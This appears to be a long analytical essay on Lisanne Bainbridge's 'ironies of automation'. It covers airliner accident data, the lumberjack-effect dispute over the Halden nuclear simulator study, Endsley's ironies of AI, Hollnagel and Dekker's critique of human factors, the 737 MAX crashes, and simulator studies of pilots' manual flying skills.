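The equipment could account for most of this fall, by a rough calculation. If only aircraft without it ever flew into terrain, the drop in their share of flights from 32 percent to 1 percent would by itself have cut the accident rate by about 97 percent. That assumption is too simple, because the airlines that kept the oldest aircraft may also have been less careful in other ways. The figures also don't separate the effect of the warning from that of the flight management system. The Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali had a flight management system, but not the later type of warning that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground.

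The other kind is loss of control in flight, which has accounted for 32 percent of fatal accidents since 2005, more than any other category. Airbus puts the rate for fourth-generation aircraft 91 percent below the rate for the third generation and credits flight envelope protection. It counts no fatal accident of this kind in a fourth-generation aircraft in the last ten years. The protection depends on the computers receiving good data. The Air France A330 that crashed in 2009, a fourth-generation aircraft, lost its stall protection when ice blocked its airspeed sensors.

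Bainbridge's main concern was the hours that people spend watching automatic equipment. By contrast, a terrain warning gives the pilot information but leaves them flying, and envelope protection works while the pilot is flying by hand, acting faster than a person could. Both are close to remedies she recommended. Airbus's figures are good evidence for particular safety devices, but they provide little evidence about the effect of long periods of automatic flight, since even first-generation airliners had autopilots.

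### A different result in light aircraft

Glass cockpits did not bring the same improvement everywhere. In 2010 the NTSB published a study of more than 8,000 light single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. It compared accidents from 2002 to 2008 in aircraft with glass cockpits and aircraft with conventional dials. The glass-cockpit aircraft had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate, and the NTSB found no significant improvement in safety.

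In one respect this is a better test than Airbus's, because the aircraft were similar, about the same age and flown in the same years, so the difference in equipment was not mixed up with 30 years of other progress. But the aircraft with glass cockpits tended to make longer trips and fly more often on instruments, while flying schools made more use of the conventional ones. Student pilots have many minor accidents near airfields and fewer fatal ones in bad weather far from home. The higher rate of fatal accidents with glass cockpits may therefore reflect the kind of flying more than the screens.

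The study is still evidence against the idea that a modern display makes flying safer by itself. An airline pilot has a second pilot, regular simulator sessions and a company that monitors flights, while the owner of a light aircraft may have only the display and its manual. The NTSB found that pilots did not always have enough information about how their systems worked and failed, and it called for training on the specific equipment they flew.

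### Worse takeovers in a safer system

Airliners could have become safer even if pilots had become worse at taking over. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose operators run a system by hand. Serious failures occur once every 1,000 hours. The operators recover from 99 percent of them and the rest end in losses, so there is one loss every 100,000 hours. Engineers then automate the system. Serious failures now occur only once every 100,000 hours, but the operators are out of practice and recover from only 80 percent of them, so there is one loss every 500,000 hours.

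| System (invented figures) | Failures per million hours | Recovered | Losses per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by hand | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Automated, skills faded | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Automated, skills kept | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |

After automation, a failure is 20 times as likely to end in a loss, but failures are so much rarer that the system is five times safer. Even if operators never recovered from a failure, the system would be no more dangerous than it was under manual control. Both sides can therefore be right, since takeovers can become more dangerous while total losses fall.

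The last line of the table shows why the irony would still matter. If the operators had kept their old skill, the automated system would have had one loss in 10 million hours instead of one in 500,000. A company deciding whether to automate should compare the first two lines, which favour automation, but the last two are the relevant comparison when it decides whether to pay for regular practice, and they favour practice. The good record of automated airliners is relevant only to the decision to automate.

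The figures also illustrate Bainbridge's claim that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year would meet a serious failure more than once a year in the manual system, but on average less than once every 60 years in the automated one.

The example favors automation by assuming that it removes failures without adding any. Suppose that it also causes mode errors, like the one at Bangalore that Sarter and Woods described. If a serious mode error occurs every 50,000 hours and operators recover from half of them, these errors add ten losses per million hours. The automated system would then have 12 losses per million hours, compared with ten under manual control. Whether automation makes a system safer overall depends on the actual rates. The overall safety trend for airliners is very good, but it does not directly measure automation's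 contribution.

Strauch accepts the general point, writing that the change in the operator's role both improves safety and puts it at risk, which he calls a critical irony that underlies the others. Improved safety is also compatible with the 1983 paper, since Bainbridge never predicted that accidents would increase. The accident record shows that modern airliners are no more dangerous than their predecessors, but it cannot show how often takeovers go badly, because nobody reports the number of takeovers. The record also comes from aviation, whereas most of her paper is about process plants. Strauch says that accidents at refineries and nuclear power stations have become rarer too, but he gives no figures.

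### The taller the tree

The invented example took it for granted that operators recover less well after automation. Some researchers dispute even that, at least for trained professionals.

The dispute is about the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine performs. A machine may gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision or carry the decision out. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work at any of these stages, and when it takes over the later ones. For example, an air traffic system that proposes a turn to separate two aircraft on converging courses has a higher degree of automation than one that only highlights them, and a system that also sends the instruction to the pilot has a higher degree still.

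Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist, and his colleagues expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance and reduce workload as long as the machine works, but to make performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Their explanation is a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. Situation awareness is close to what Bainbridge called the overview.

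The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 studies. Each study varied the degree of automation and measured how well people did the task with it. Each also measured how people performed when the automation unexpectedly failed, how aware they were of the situation beforehand, or both. With more automation, routine performance was better and workload lower, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse after a failure. This account comes from *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), a defence of the effect by four researchers, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis.

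Wickens and colleagues give the example of a computer that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. If the effect holds, surgeons with a highly automated version should work faster and more accurately than surgeons with a simpler one, but do worse when the computer makes a mistake.

Few of the studies in the meta-analysis tested real operators in realistic settings, which is its weakness. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this and say that little such evidence existed when they collected the studies in 2013. A student who has practised a simplified control task for an hour may have very little understanding to fall back on when the automation fails, far less than a licensed operator with ten years' experience.

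Mica Endsley, an American engineer known for her research on situation awareness, made a related claim in 2017, which she called the automation conundrum. As Strauch quotes it, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely people are to know critical information and be able to take over. This resembles Bainbridge's general irony but puts it in a form researchers can test, since they can measure both the amount of automation and its reliability. It mainly adds reliability to the lumberjack effect, which concerns how much of the task the machine does. If two autopilots did the same work, Endsley would expect pilots to be less ready to take over from the one that hardly ever fails.

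Endsley does not regard the conundrum as a fixed law. She proposed that designers could improve operators' response by paying attention to display quality, the level of automation and the kind of control they have.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The main challenge came from Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. The institute ran the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme with a simulated nuclear control room. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list automation studies the project ran from 1997 onwards, on subjects including trust, types of automation and automated procedures. The subtitle, "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", suggests that they started with more faith in the idea.

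In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, which grew out of an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions in complex workplaces. They also asked why guidance for designers relied so heavily on a model that might not predict much.

Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the predictions with professional operators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant rather than a single task. Eight licensed crews of three worked with a computerised system that helped them carry out procedures. The system could be set to manual or to one of three increasing degrees of automation, and every crew used all four settings, each in a different variant of the scenario.

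Each scenario ran as follows:

1. **The test.** The crew spent about half an hour on a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One failed, which left a large relief valve stuck open. The crew could stop the flow by closing a second valve, called a block valve.
2. **The disturbance.** Something else then went wrong in the plant, such as a leak or the failure of a pump. The relief system came into action, and the stuck valve threatened to cool the reactor too quickly and let coolant escape.
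3. **The shutdown.** The reactor shut down automatically. This brought the relief system into action again, and the crew once more had to deal with the stuck valve.

The lumberjack effect implies that crews with more automation should have had lower workloads but been less aware of the situation and worse at handling the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. This trend accounted for 30 percent of the variation in awareness scores, and a trend that strong would appear by chance only about once in 100 such experiments.

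They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work. Elsewhere in the article they went further and wrote that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues praised the experiment's realism but thought it could not support such a strong statement. Their most basic objection was that the automation had not failed. The effect is about people whose automation breaks down or gives wrong advice, but in the simulator a valve broke while the computerised procedures worked as designed. A good assistant that keeps working might well help people handle a broken valve, and more assistance might help them more.

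Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that operators can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire might therefore have measured general knowledge of the plant instead of awareness of what was happening at the time.

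The crews themselves, however, reported more trouble staying in the loop as the degree of automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight. They added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

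Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their position. To address the objection about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They again found no effect of automation on response time or performance that was close to statistically significant. This considerably weakens the objection, though they could still have missed a small effect.

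Neither side persuaded the other. In a 2021 talk for NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens still presented the effect as a sound generalisation. Endsley later supported four of the five objections but disagreed with the one about the valve, because many real failures of automation begin with a fault in the equipment around it. She is surely right, since nothing inside the automation had broken at San Francisco and Bangalore, and the pilots still had to recover from what it did.

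Endsley also doubted that a crew that had met one stuck valve would be much surprised by the next, and surprise is a large part of why taking over from automation is hard. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution had not become routine. Some crews discovered the block valve and others did not, and the time they took varied as other problems accumulated. Their reply shows that the task remained difficult, but not that the later failures were unexpected.

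They also disagreed about the few other experiments in realistic settings. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, the controllers tended to do better by hand, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Endsley counts this as support for the lumberjack effect, while Jamieson and Skraaning do not. They disagree in the same way about Calhoun and colleagues' experiment on routing unmanned aircraft, which had only six participants and showed a trend in the predicted direction.

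These readings reflect a disagreement about who has to prove what. Endsley holds that more automation makes trouble more likely, depending on the display, the task and the competing demands on people's attention. She also points to the many accidents in which experienced operators were out of the loop. Those accidents show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not that it grows with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model, as published, predicts an effect of automation without such conditions. If the effect appears only with certain displays or tasks, they want the model's supporters to say so and revise the model.

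Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument on this last point. A designer choosing between two degrees of automation for a control room cannot assume that the higher one will make failures worse. But their evidence does not justify assuming the opposite, because it comes mainly from one kind of plant and one kind of automation, and its most striking result depends on a disputed questionnaire.

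The dispute does not address much of Bainbridge's argument, including her claim about skill loss. Participants in a typical laboratory study have no long-held skill to lose, and the Halden crews were licensed professionals who were unlikely to lose their skills in an afternoon. The crews also did not sit through hours in which nothing happened. The Halden experiment is most relevant to her concern that operators lack an overview of the plant. It gives some reason to think that professionals who are busy with a task can keep track of a plant while a computer does part of the work.

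The computer's behavior may also help explain the result. When the relief valve failed to close, the automated procedure could not go on to its next step and stopped, which showed the crew that something was wrong and where. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems that fail obviously, and the Halden crews had something close to that. A controller that compensated for the open valve without alerting the crew would have been a harder test.

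## The view that the ironies extend to AI and to human factors itself

Like most of the automation that researchers had studied since 1983, the computerised procedures at Halden followed steps that people had written down. Later writers have asked whether Bainbridge's argument also covers machines that do part of a person's thinking, or that learn from data instead of following written rules. The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker apply the argument to the methods of human factors itself.

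### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that uses specialists' rules, such as "if the pressure falls while the flow rises, suspect a leak", to diagnose problems or recommend actions. Fox (1990) wrote in *Safe expert systems* that medicine and industrial process control were increasingly using computers to support critical decisions, and that concern about the dangers was growing.

Process Engineering's *Send for an EXPERT* describes an expert system that BP was developing with several other companies to detect problems before they set off any alarms. A BP researcher explained that a flood of alarms could completely overload an operator's ability to reason. Bainbridge had wanted automatic equipment to watch for unusual movements in the process, so she might have welcomed this system. But she had also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly, and the same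 question applies to an expert system that gives the warning.

Bainbridge took up the subject in "Will expert systems solve the operator's problems?", a paper for a September 1990 workshop in Siófok, Hungary. She describes it as applying the ironies to "cognitive automation", in which computers take over part of a person's thinking instead of controlling equipment. The paper appeared in the workshop's proceedings and, a year later, in a French translation, and a copy is on her website.

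Bainbridge already gave reasons in 1983 to doubt that expert systems would solve the operator's problems. She wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out what to do for themselves, and that their actions fit together less well. People who follow advice also get no practice in being "intelligent". She added that if they merely pass on the computer's instructions, the computer might as well work the equipment directly.

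Suppose an expert system recommends that an operator shut down a pump because a bearing is failing. An operator who simply obeys only adds delay, while one who doubts the advice has to retrace the computer's reasoning to find where they disagree with it. Bainbridge thought this was possible only if the computer reasoned by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow. An expert system can at least list the rules it has applied.

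Bainbridge now calls her 1990 paper primitive in many ways, but says it did warn of trouble. She thinks AI is entering office work with much enthusiasm and little thought about its wider effects, and raises some of the same concerns. She argues that people still perceive, think and remember as they did in the 1960s, even though tasks and technology may have changed dramatically.

That is a good reason to expect skills to fade in an office as they do in a control room. Her argument about the missing overview applies less well to office work, because it depends on the time pressure an operator faces when, for example, a tank is overflowing. Someone checking a computer's draft of a contract can usually take an hour to read the file.

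### Endsley's five ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) reviewed Bainbridge's argument 40 years after it was published. She thinks the old problems, including lost skills, greater complexity and heavier mental workload, apply equally to AI. They come from the change in people's role, so a machine's supervisor will have them whether engineers programmed it line by line or trained it on data.

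To show that these difficulties persist, she cites a review by Gawron, which found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand and work with the automation. The review confirms that the problem is real, but all of those accidents involved conventional automation, so her case that AI has the same problem rests on the argument about roles.

Endsley then adds five ironies of her own. The table shortens her wording and matches each one to the eight claims.

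| Endsley's irony | Claims it extends | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI is still not that intelligent | Leftover tasks | A newer list of things machines do badly |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Checking a better decision-maker | No written rules to inspect, and behaviour that changes |
| The more capable the AI, the less people adapt to make up for its shortcomings | Missing overview, failed monitoring | People misjudge their own awareness |
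| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Hidden failure, designer error | The AI's advice influences the person checking it |
| The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its trustworthiness | None directly | Fluent language removes the usual cues |

Endsley's irony of limited intelligence rests on the AI systems of 2023. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information it already had and predict the next words, and that systems trained on data handled novel situations poorly. Much of this is now out of date, because in 2025 and 2026 AI systems solved open problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

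Each of the other four ironies describes a difficulty that grows as AI improves, so none of them depends on AI being weak. They require only that the AI sometimes fails and that a person is expected to notice. However, Endsley expects people to stay involved mainly because AI is too limited to take over tasks completely. Bainbridge's reasons, the cost of full automation and public distrust of unmanned high-risk systems, have held up better.

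People predict what a machine will do from a mental model, their own idea of how it works. Bainbridge was discussing decisions that engineers could fully specify, so somebody could in principle check them later, even if the operator couldn't in time. Endsley says that even the developers of a system trained on data often don't know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to build a mental model from experience, and they often get it wrong. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues, who found that such mistaken models strongly resist correction.

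The AI may also change. A driver may learn that a car's vision system struggles in fog but handles snow well. If an update then improves its performance in fog and makes it slightly worse in snow, the driver will watch closely in the wrong weather. The driver's knowledge is out of date, rather than faded through disuse as Bainbridge feared. The 737-300 pilots whose airline ran three versions of the flight software had a mild form of this problem, but their computer rejected a wrong entry, while a driver gets no such signal.

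People can often compensate for an unreliable machine by paying more attention when they think it may have trouble, or by acting cautiously when they feel unsure. This works only if they know when they have lost track of the situation. Endsley reports that her analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's awareness of a situation and how aware they thought they were. If so, operators who have lost track may see no reason to catch up. This is a valuable addition to Bainbridge, who says little about whether operators know what they are missing.

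Endsley's other evidence is weaker. In a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported growing complacent. Endsley sees a conflict between these answers, but they could come from different drivers, since the two figures add up to less than 100 percent. She also suggests that both could be true of the same driver, who may look around more at some times and lose focus at others.

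She expects the problem to be worse with AI than with older automation, because AI can work in a wider range of conditions and is harder to understand. This prediction follows from her automation conundrum, which Jamieson and Skraaning dispute. She cites no experiment that directly compares the two kinds of system.

Endsley uses "bias" broadly, to cover any use of an AI system in conditions that differ from its training, as well as the racial and gender bias that some hiring and face-recognition systems have shown. *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview with her in the journal of Norway's offshore safety regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, gives the example of an image generator that usually draws a man when asked for a doctor. That bias is easy to spot, but she says biases become harder to recognise as systems become more advanced.

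In Bainbridge's example of a leaking tank, the controller hid the leak by compensating for it. Bias in an AI system is hidden for a different reason. The system's answers are good in familiar cases, and there is no sign when they stop being good. The person checking for errors has also seen the AI's answer. People tend to start from a recommendation and look for evidence that supports it, so the check is less independent than it appears.

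In an invented example, an AI system makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. A reviewer who decides each case before seeing the recommendation catches eight of the ten. If seeing the recommendation first leads the reviewer to accept half the wrong ones, five errors get through instead of two. The review still helps, but much less than its designers assumed. Asking reviewers to decide first would restore their independence, but it would mean doing all the work twice, which is roughly what happened in the Ephrath study Bainbridge cited.

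People decide how far to trust information by looking at its source, its age, the conditions under which it was collected, and whether other data conflict with it. Endsley argues that a chatbot removes these cues by blending many sources into one confident answer. Developers want natural language because it makes a system easier to use, but it also makes the system's answers harder to judge. None of Bainbridge's eight claims covers this problem, though it breaks her rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

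As evidence, Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. The test shows that a 2023 chatbot could repeat falsehoods, but it did not measure whether people believed them or would have found them less convincing in another form. A direct test would give one group answers in fluent prose and another group the same answers as a list with sources and dates, then compare how well each group told true from false.

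### Making AI easier to supervise

Many of Endsley's remedies resemble Bainbridge's. She wants people to keep meaningful tasks, practise working without the AI, and have time to rebuild their awareness before they take control. She also recommends refresher training whenever an AI system changes, and testing the person and the AI together before anyone uses the system where safety is at stake. Testing only the software could miss problems that arise from how people use it.

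Her most specific proposal is that AI systems should be transparent, showing what they have perceived, how they interpret it, what they expect to happen and how well they can do the task in current conditions. She cites two large reviews that found that transparency improved people's awareness and trust. She expects less from explanations of individual decisions, because people who have to act quickly don't have time to study them.

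Endsley also wants AI that can detect when it reaches its limits and signal for help. Norman had hoped for something similar in 1989. But Endsley also says that more intelligent AI is harder to understand. A system that signaled only when it needed help would spare people much of the monitoring they do badly. In the rare case when it failed to signal, the problem would be left to someone who had come to rely on the signal.

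### Work as imagined and work as done

In *The ironies of human factors*, published online in December 2024, Hollnagel and Dekker define an irony as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it. They attribute this definition to Bainbridge, but it is closer to a phrase in her abstract than to her actual definition, which is broader.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors has treated people as unreliable machine parts since its early days. In 1951 Paul Fitts, the American psychologist who devised the Fitts list, wrote of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". The field has therefore tried to make people's performance less variable through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker think this is a mistake, because systems work only when people vary what they do to suit the circumstances.

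Their argument is based on the gap between work as imagined, which is what designers, managers and colleagues assume people do or ought to do, and work as done, which is what people actually do. The two always differ because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which people will work, and people close the gap by adapting.

A written procedure describes work as imagined. Managers often assume that it is complete and blame accidents on people who did not comply. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that in an unusual situation, departing from a procedure can be safer than following it. Bainbridge had already found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The newer argument extends her point to any job with written rules, automated or not.

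Hollnagel and Dekker describe training using a comparison that Taylor and Garvey made in 1959 with Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit them to his bed. Training "shortens" people when it teaches them only what a task requires, and "lengthens" them when it prepares them for work that nobody can do naturally, such as flying an airliner. They say that training has produced at least three ironies but do not list them. The clearest one in their discussion is that people trained only for the expected work are poorly prepared when something else happens.

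Their best example of an irony of design comes from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of a new monitoring system in operating rooms. The teams needed to follow rapid changes in the blood pressure of patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. The designers had imagined people reading the monitor, but technicians first had to set it up before each operation. They plugged in the sensor cables, labelled the channels, set the sensors to zero, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and brought that window up on the screen. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to create it again every time.

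### People as automata

Hollnagel and Dekker describe automation using the theory of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. One rule, λ(*s*, *i*), gives the next state from the current state *s* and the input *i*, and another, δ(*s*, *i*), gives the output. The same input can therefore have different results in different states. At Bangalore, for example, the input was the selection of a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was in the altitude acquisition phase, the next state was open descent, with the engines at idle.

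If the machine has no rule for an input, it may do nothing or go to a default state. If its designers have defined the input too loosely, it may go to a state nobody anticipated. To prevent this, the designers have to ensure that users give only inputs the machine recognises and read its displays only as intended. In effect, Hollnagel and Dekker argue, the designers must treat the user as an automaton too. People don't behave like automatons, because how they interpret a display depends on what else is going on.

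This neat account of mode errors explains why a pilot needs to know the rules and the current state as well as the controls. It is less convincing as an argument against constraining people, because a menu that offers only valid choices limits what users can do but also prevents some of the errors that Hollnagel and Dekker describe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia the following year, killed 346 people. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training for the new model. It added software to smooth out the differences between the models but did not tell pilots or airlines about it. When the software forced the nose down, the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance".

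A short official summary by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which is not an investigation report, supports part of this. According to the summary, investigators attributed both crashes to a new system that automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft risked stalling, and pilots lacked adequate training in turning the system off when it activated in error. The summary does not mention secrecy. Hollnagel and Dekker base that claim partly on a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The claim that pilots never knew about the software can be fully true only of the first crash, because the software's existence had become public before the second.

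Hollnagel and Dekker also write that nobody in the cockpit could have imagined the work needed to save the aircraft. That goes too far if pilots could have turned the system off, as the Norwegian summary implies. They needed to know that the system existed, how to recognise that it had gone wrong and how to stop it, and Boeing could have taught them all of this.

On this account, the MAX is an irony under any definition, because software intended to spare pilots extra training created an emergency for which they needed that training. The case also fits Bainbridge's claim about designer error. But it is weak evidence that training suppresses useful variability, because the pilots had too little training, and Hollnagel and Dekker themselves say that more would have given them a chance to stretch their abilities.

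### When variability does harm

The pipeline rupture at Marshall supports the other side of the argument, because strict compliance would have been much safer. Enbridge's staff were adapting to circumstances as they understood them when they broke the company's own 10-minute limit and kept pumping, and most of the oil escaped as a result.

Hollnagel and Dekker want managers to keep variability within acceptable limits by finding out how people really work. They suggest asking staff, "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". This is sensible advice, but a manager cannot use it to predict which departures from a rule will prevent an accident and which will cause one.

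Hollnagel and Dekker's thesis is also difficult to refute. When work goes well, they can credit people's adaptations, and when it goes badly, they can blame the design or procedure that made adaptation necessary. Strauch's use of accidents had a similar weakness. Hollnagel and Dekker do make one testable claim, that attempts to constrain people's performance make it more variable. The operating-room study illustrates this well, but researchers would need to compare more and less constrained workplaces to show that it generally happens.

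### Has "irony" become a label?

With so many extensions, "irony" could come to mean any unwanted effect of technology, and some recent work supports this concern. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) examined what website and app designers were writing about generative AI in more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit posts with 1,575 comments. Many expected AI to take over repetitive tasks, but some worried about losing skills. One thought that verifying AI's output cancelled out the time it saved. The study reported opinions and did not measure anyone's skill.

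Shukla and colleagues list automation surprises and the way automation can disguise an operator's poor performance among the "core ironies noted by Bainbridge". Neither is in her 1983 paper, and Strauch presented the second as a new irony. They also describe a flight crew who did not notice that they were 70 miles off course, and suggest that this may show a loss of skill, though it sounds more like failed monitoring. Friedrichsen stays closer to the original in *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software blog post that quotes Bainbridge's definitions of irony and paradox in full.

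Bainbridge used the word "irony" loosely. She applied it to odd pay differences, and she called it an "ironic but sensible" suggestion that control rooms with computer displays should keep directly wired displays for the most important information. The term never named a single mechanism, so later writers have not stretched it.

A better answer to the charge is that several of her main claims share a mechanism. Automation relies on the operator to step in when it fails, but it takes away the practice and the overview that the operator needs to do so. More generally, a change weakens an ability that the changed system still depends on. This is a much narrower category than unwanted effects. A control system that costs twice its budget is a disappointment, but its operation does not depend on the wasted money.

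Most of Endsley's ironies meet this stricter standard. AI with hidden biases depends on people to correct those biases, but its recommendations weaken people's independent judgement. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts depends on readers to notice the errors, but its fluent style removes the cues they would use. Her claim that AI is not very intelligent does not meet the standard, because it describes a limitation, and a limitation is not ironic unless something makes it worse.

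The 737 MAX is also an irony in Bainbridge's sense, since its safety depended on pilots recognising and stopping a faulty system, and Boeing's approach to training left them without the knowledge to do so. The operating-room monitor does not qualify, because the staff remained fully able to do the extra work it gave them.

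## Do pilots of automated aircraft lose their skills?

Skill loss is the easiest of Bainbridge's eight claims to test directly, because researchers can put working airline pilots in a simulator, turn off the automation and measure how well they fly. Reviewers who relied on accidents assumed the loss instead of measuring it.

Bainbridge expected both manual and cognitive skills to fade. A pilot's manual skills include scanning the instruments and moving the controls by the right amount. Cognitive skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising a faulty instrument. Some evidence suggests that manual skills survive disuse better than cognitive skills, so she may have been right only about cognitive skills.

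### Flying on raw data

In most of these experiments the pilots fly on "raw data", which means they use the basic instruments with the autopilot and flight director switched off. A flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls, so pilots who fly by hand with it on may be practising only part of the skill.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a test in which 30 US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, and a 2 meant major deviations lasting more than 10 seconds. The average was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for the takeoff to less than 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern while waiting). Yet all 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could use raw data to fly an engine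 failure on takeoff, an instrument approach and a missed approach (breaking off the landing and climbing away).

These pilots had all met the standard at some time, so the grades suggest a real decline, but they don't show what caused it. Gillen had no comparison group from less automated aircraft and no earlier grades for the same pilots. The worst result was for a manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely, if ever, fly on raw data.

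### Recent practice against career experience

Ebbatson's (2009) doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, compared pilots who often flew by hand with those who seldom did. Its main experiment also led to a journal article in 2010. The 66 participants flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fare airline. They had made about 25 flights each in the previous month, but had hand-flown an average of only three approaches, and some had hand-flown none.

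Each pilot flew a 737 simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They followed the two radio beams of an instrument landing system, the localizer for left and right and the glideslope for height, in a crosswind. Low cloud then hid the runway and forced a missed approach. An examiner rated 78 percent of the pilots good and 22 percent tolerable but weak. All had just passed their yearly licence check, so they were probably in better practice than usual.

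Total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure of performance, but recent hand flying did. Pilots who had hand-flown more approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed during descent. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in steadiness. These pilots also made smaller control movements. Bainbridge thought this refinement of gain and timing would deteriorate first, and the experiment measured it more directly than any accident report could.

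Earlier experience mattered less. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on older, less automated airliners followed the beams no more accurately than the others, but they made calmer control movements, mainly in the missed approach.

The experiment used 74 measures of performance, so at the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about four significant correlations. Ebbatson found 12 with recent practice and six with career experience. The result for recent practice is therefore fairly convincing, but the one for career experience could be mostly due to chance.

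Cause and effect could also run the other way. Airline pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and good pilots may do so more often. Practice would then correlate with skill even if it did nothing to maintain it.

### Short-haul and long-haul crews

Pilots have less choice about how often they land, which depends mostly on the length of their flights. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied 126 randomly selected pilots at a European airline, comparing short-haul pilots, who land more often, with long-haul pilots. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340.

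| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Comparing the groups makes it possible to separate recent practice from time since training. The long-haul first officers had left flight school about six years more recently than the short-haul captains, but they landed only a seventh as often. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy and that the long-haul pilots did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if skill depended only on time since flight school. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school or total experience did.

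The simulator flight lasted about ten minutes, with gusty wind, light rain and cloud down to 270 feet. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) analysed the same flights in more detail. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the short-haul pilots typically deviated from the localizer by 0.12 to 0.15 of a dot (a dot is one division on the cockpit display), and the long-haul pilots by 0.24 to 0.28. The long-haul pilots also moved the stick more, and more often moved it in two directions at once. Pilots call this "stirring the pot", and Airbus instructors advise against it because it is less precise.

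The average long-haul pilot was about half as accurate as the average short-haul pilot but still well within the licensing limit of one dot. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limit at some point and would have failed a licensing test. The 57 pilots were probably among the 126, so their results are not independent confirmation.

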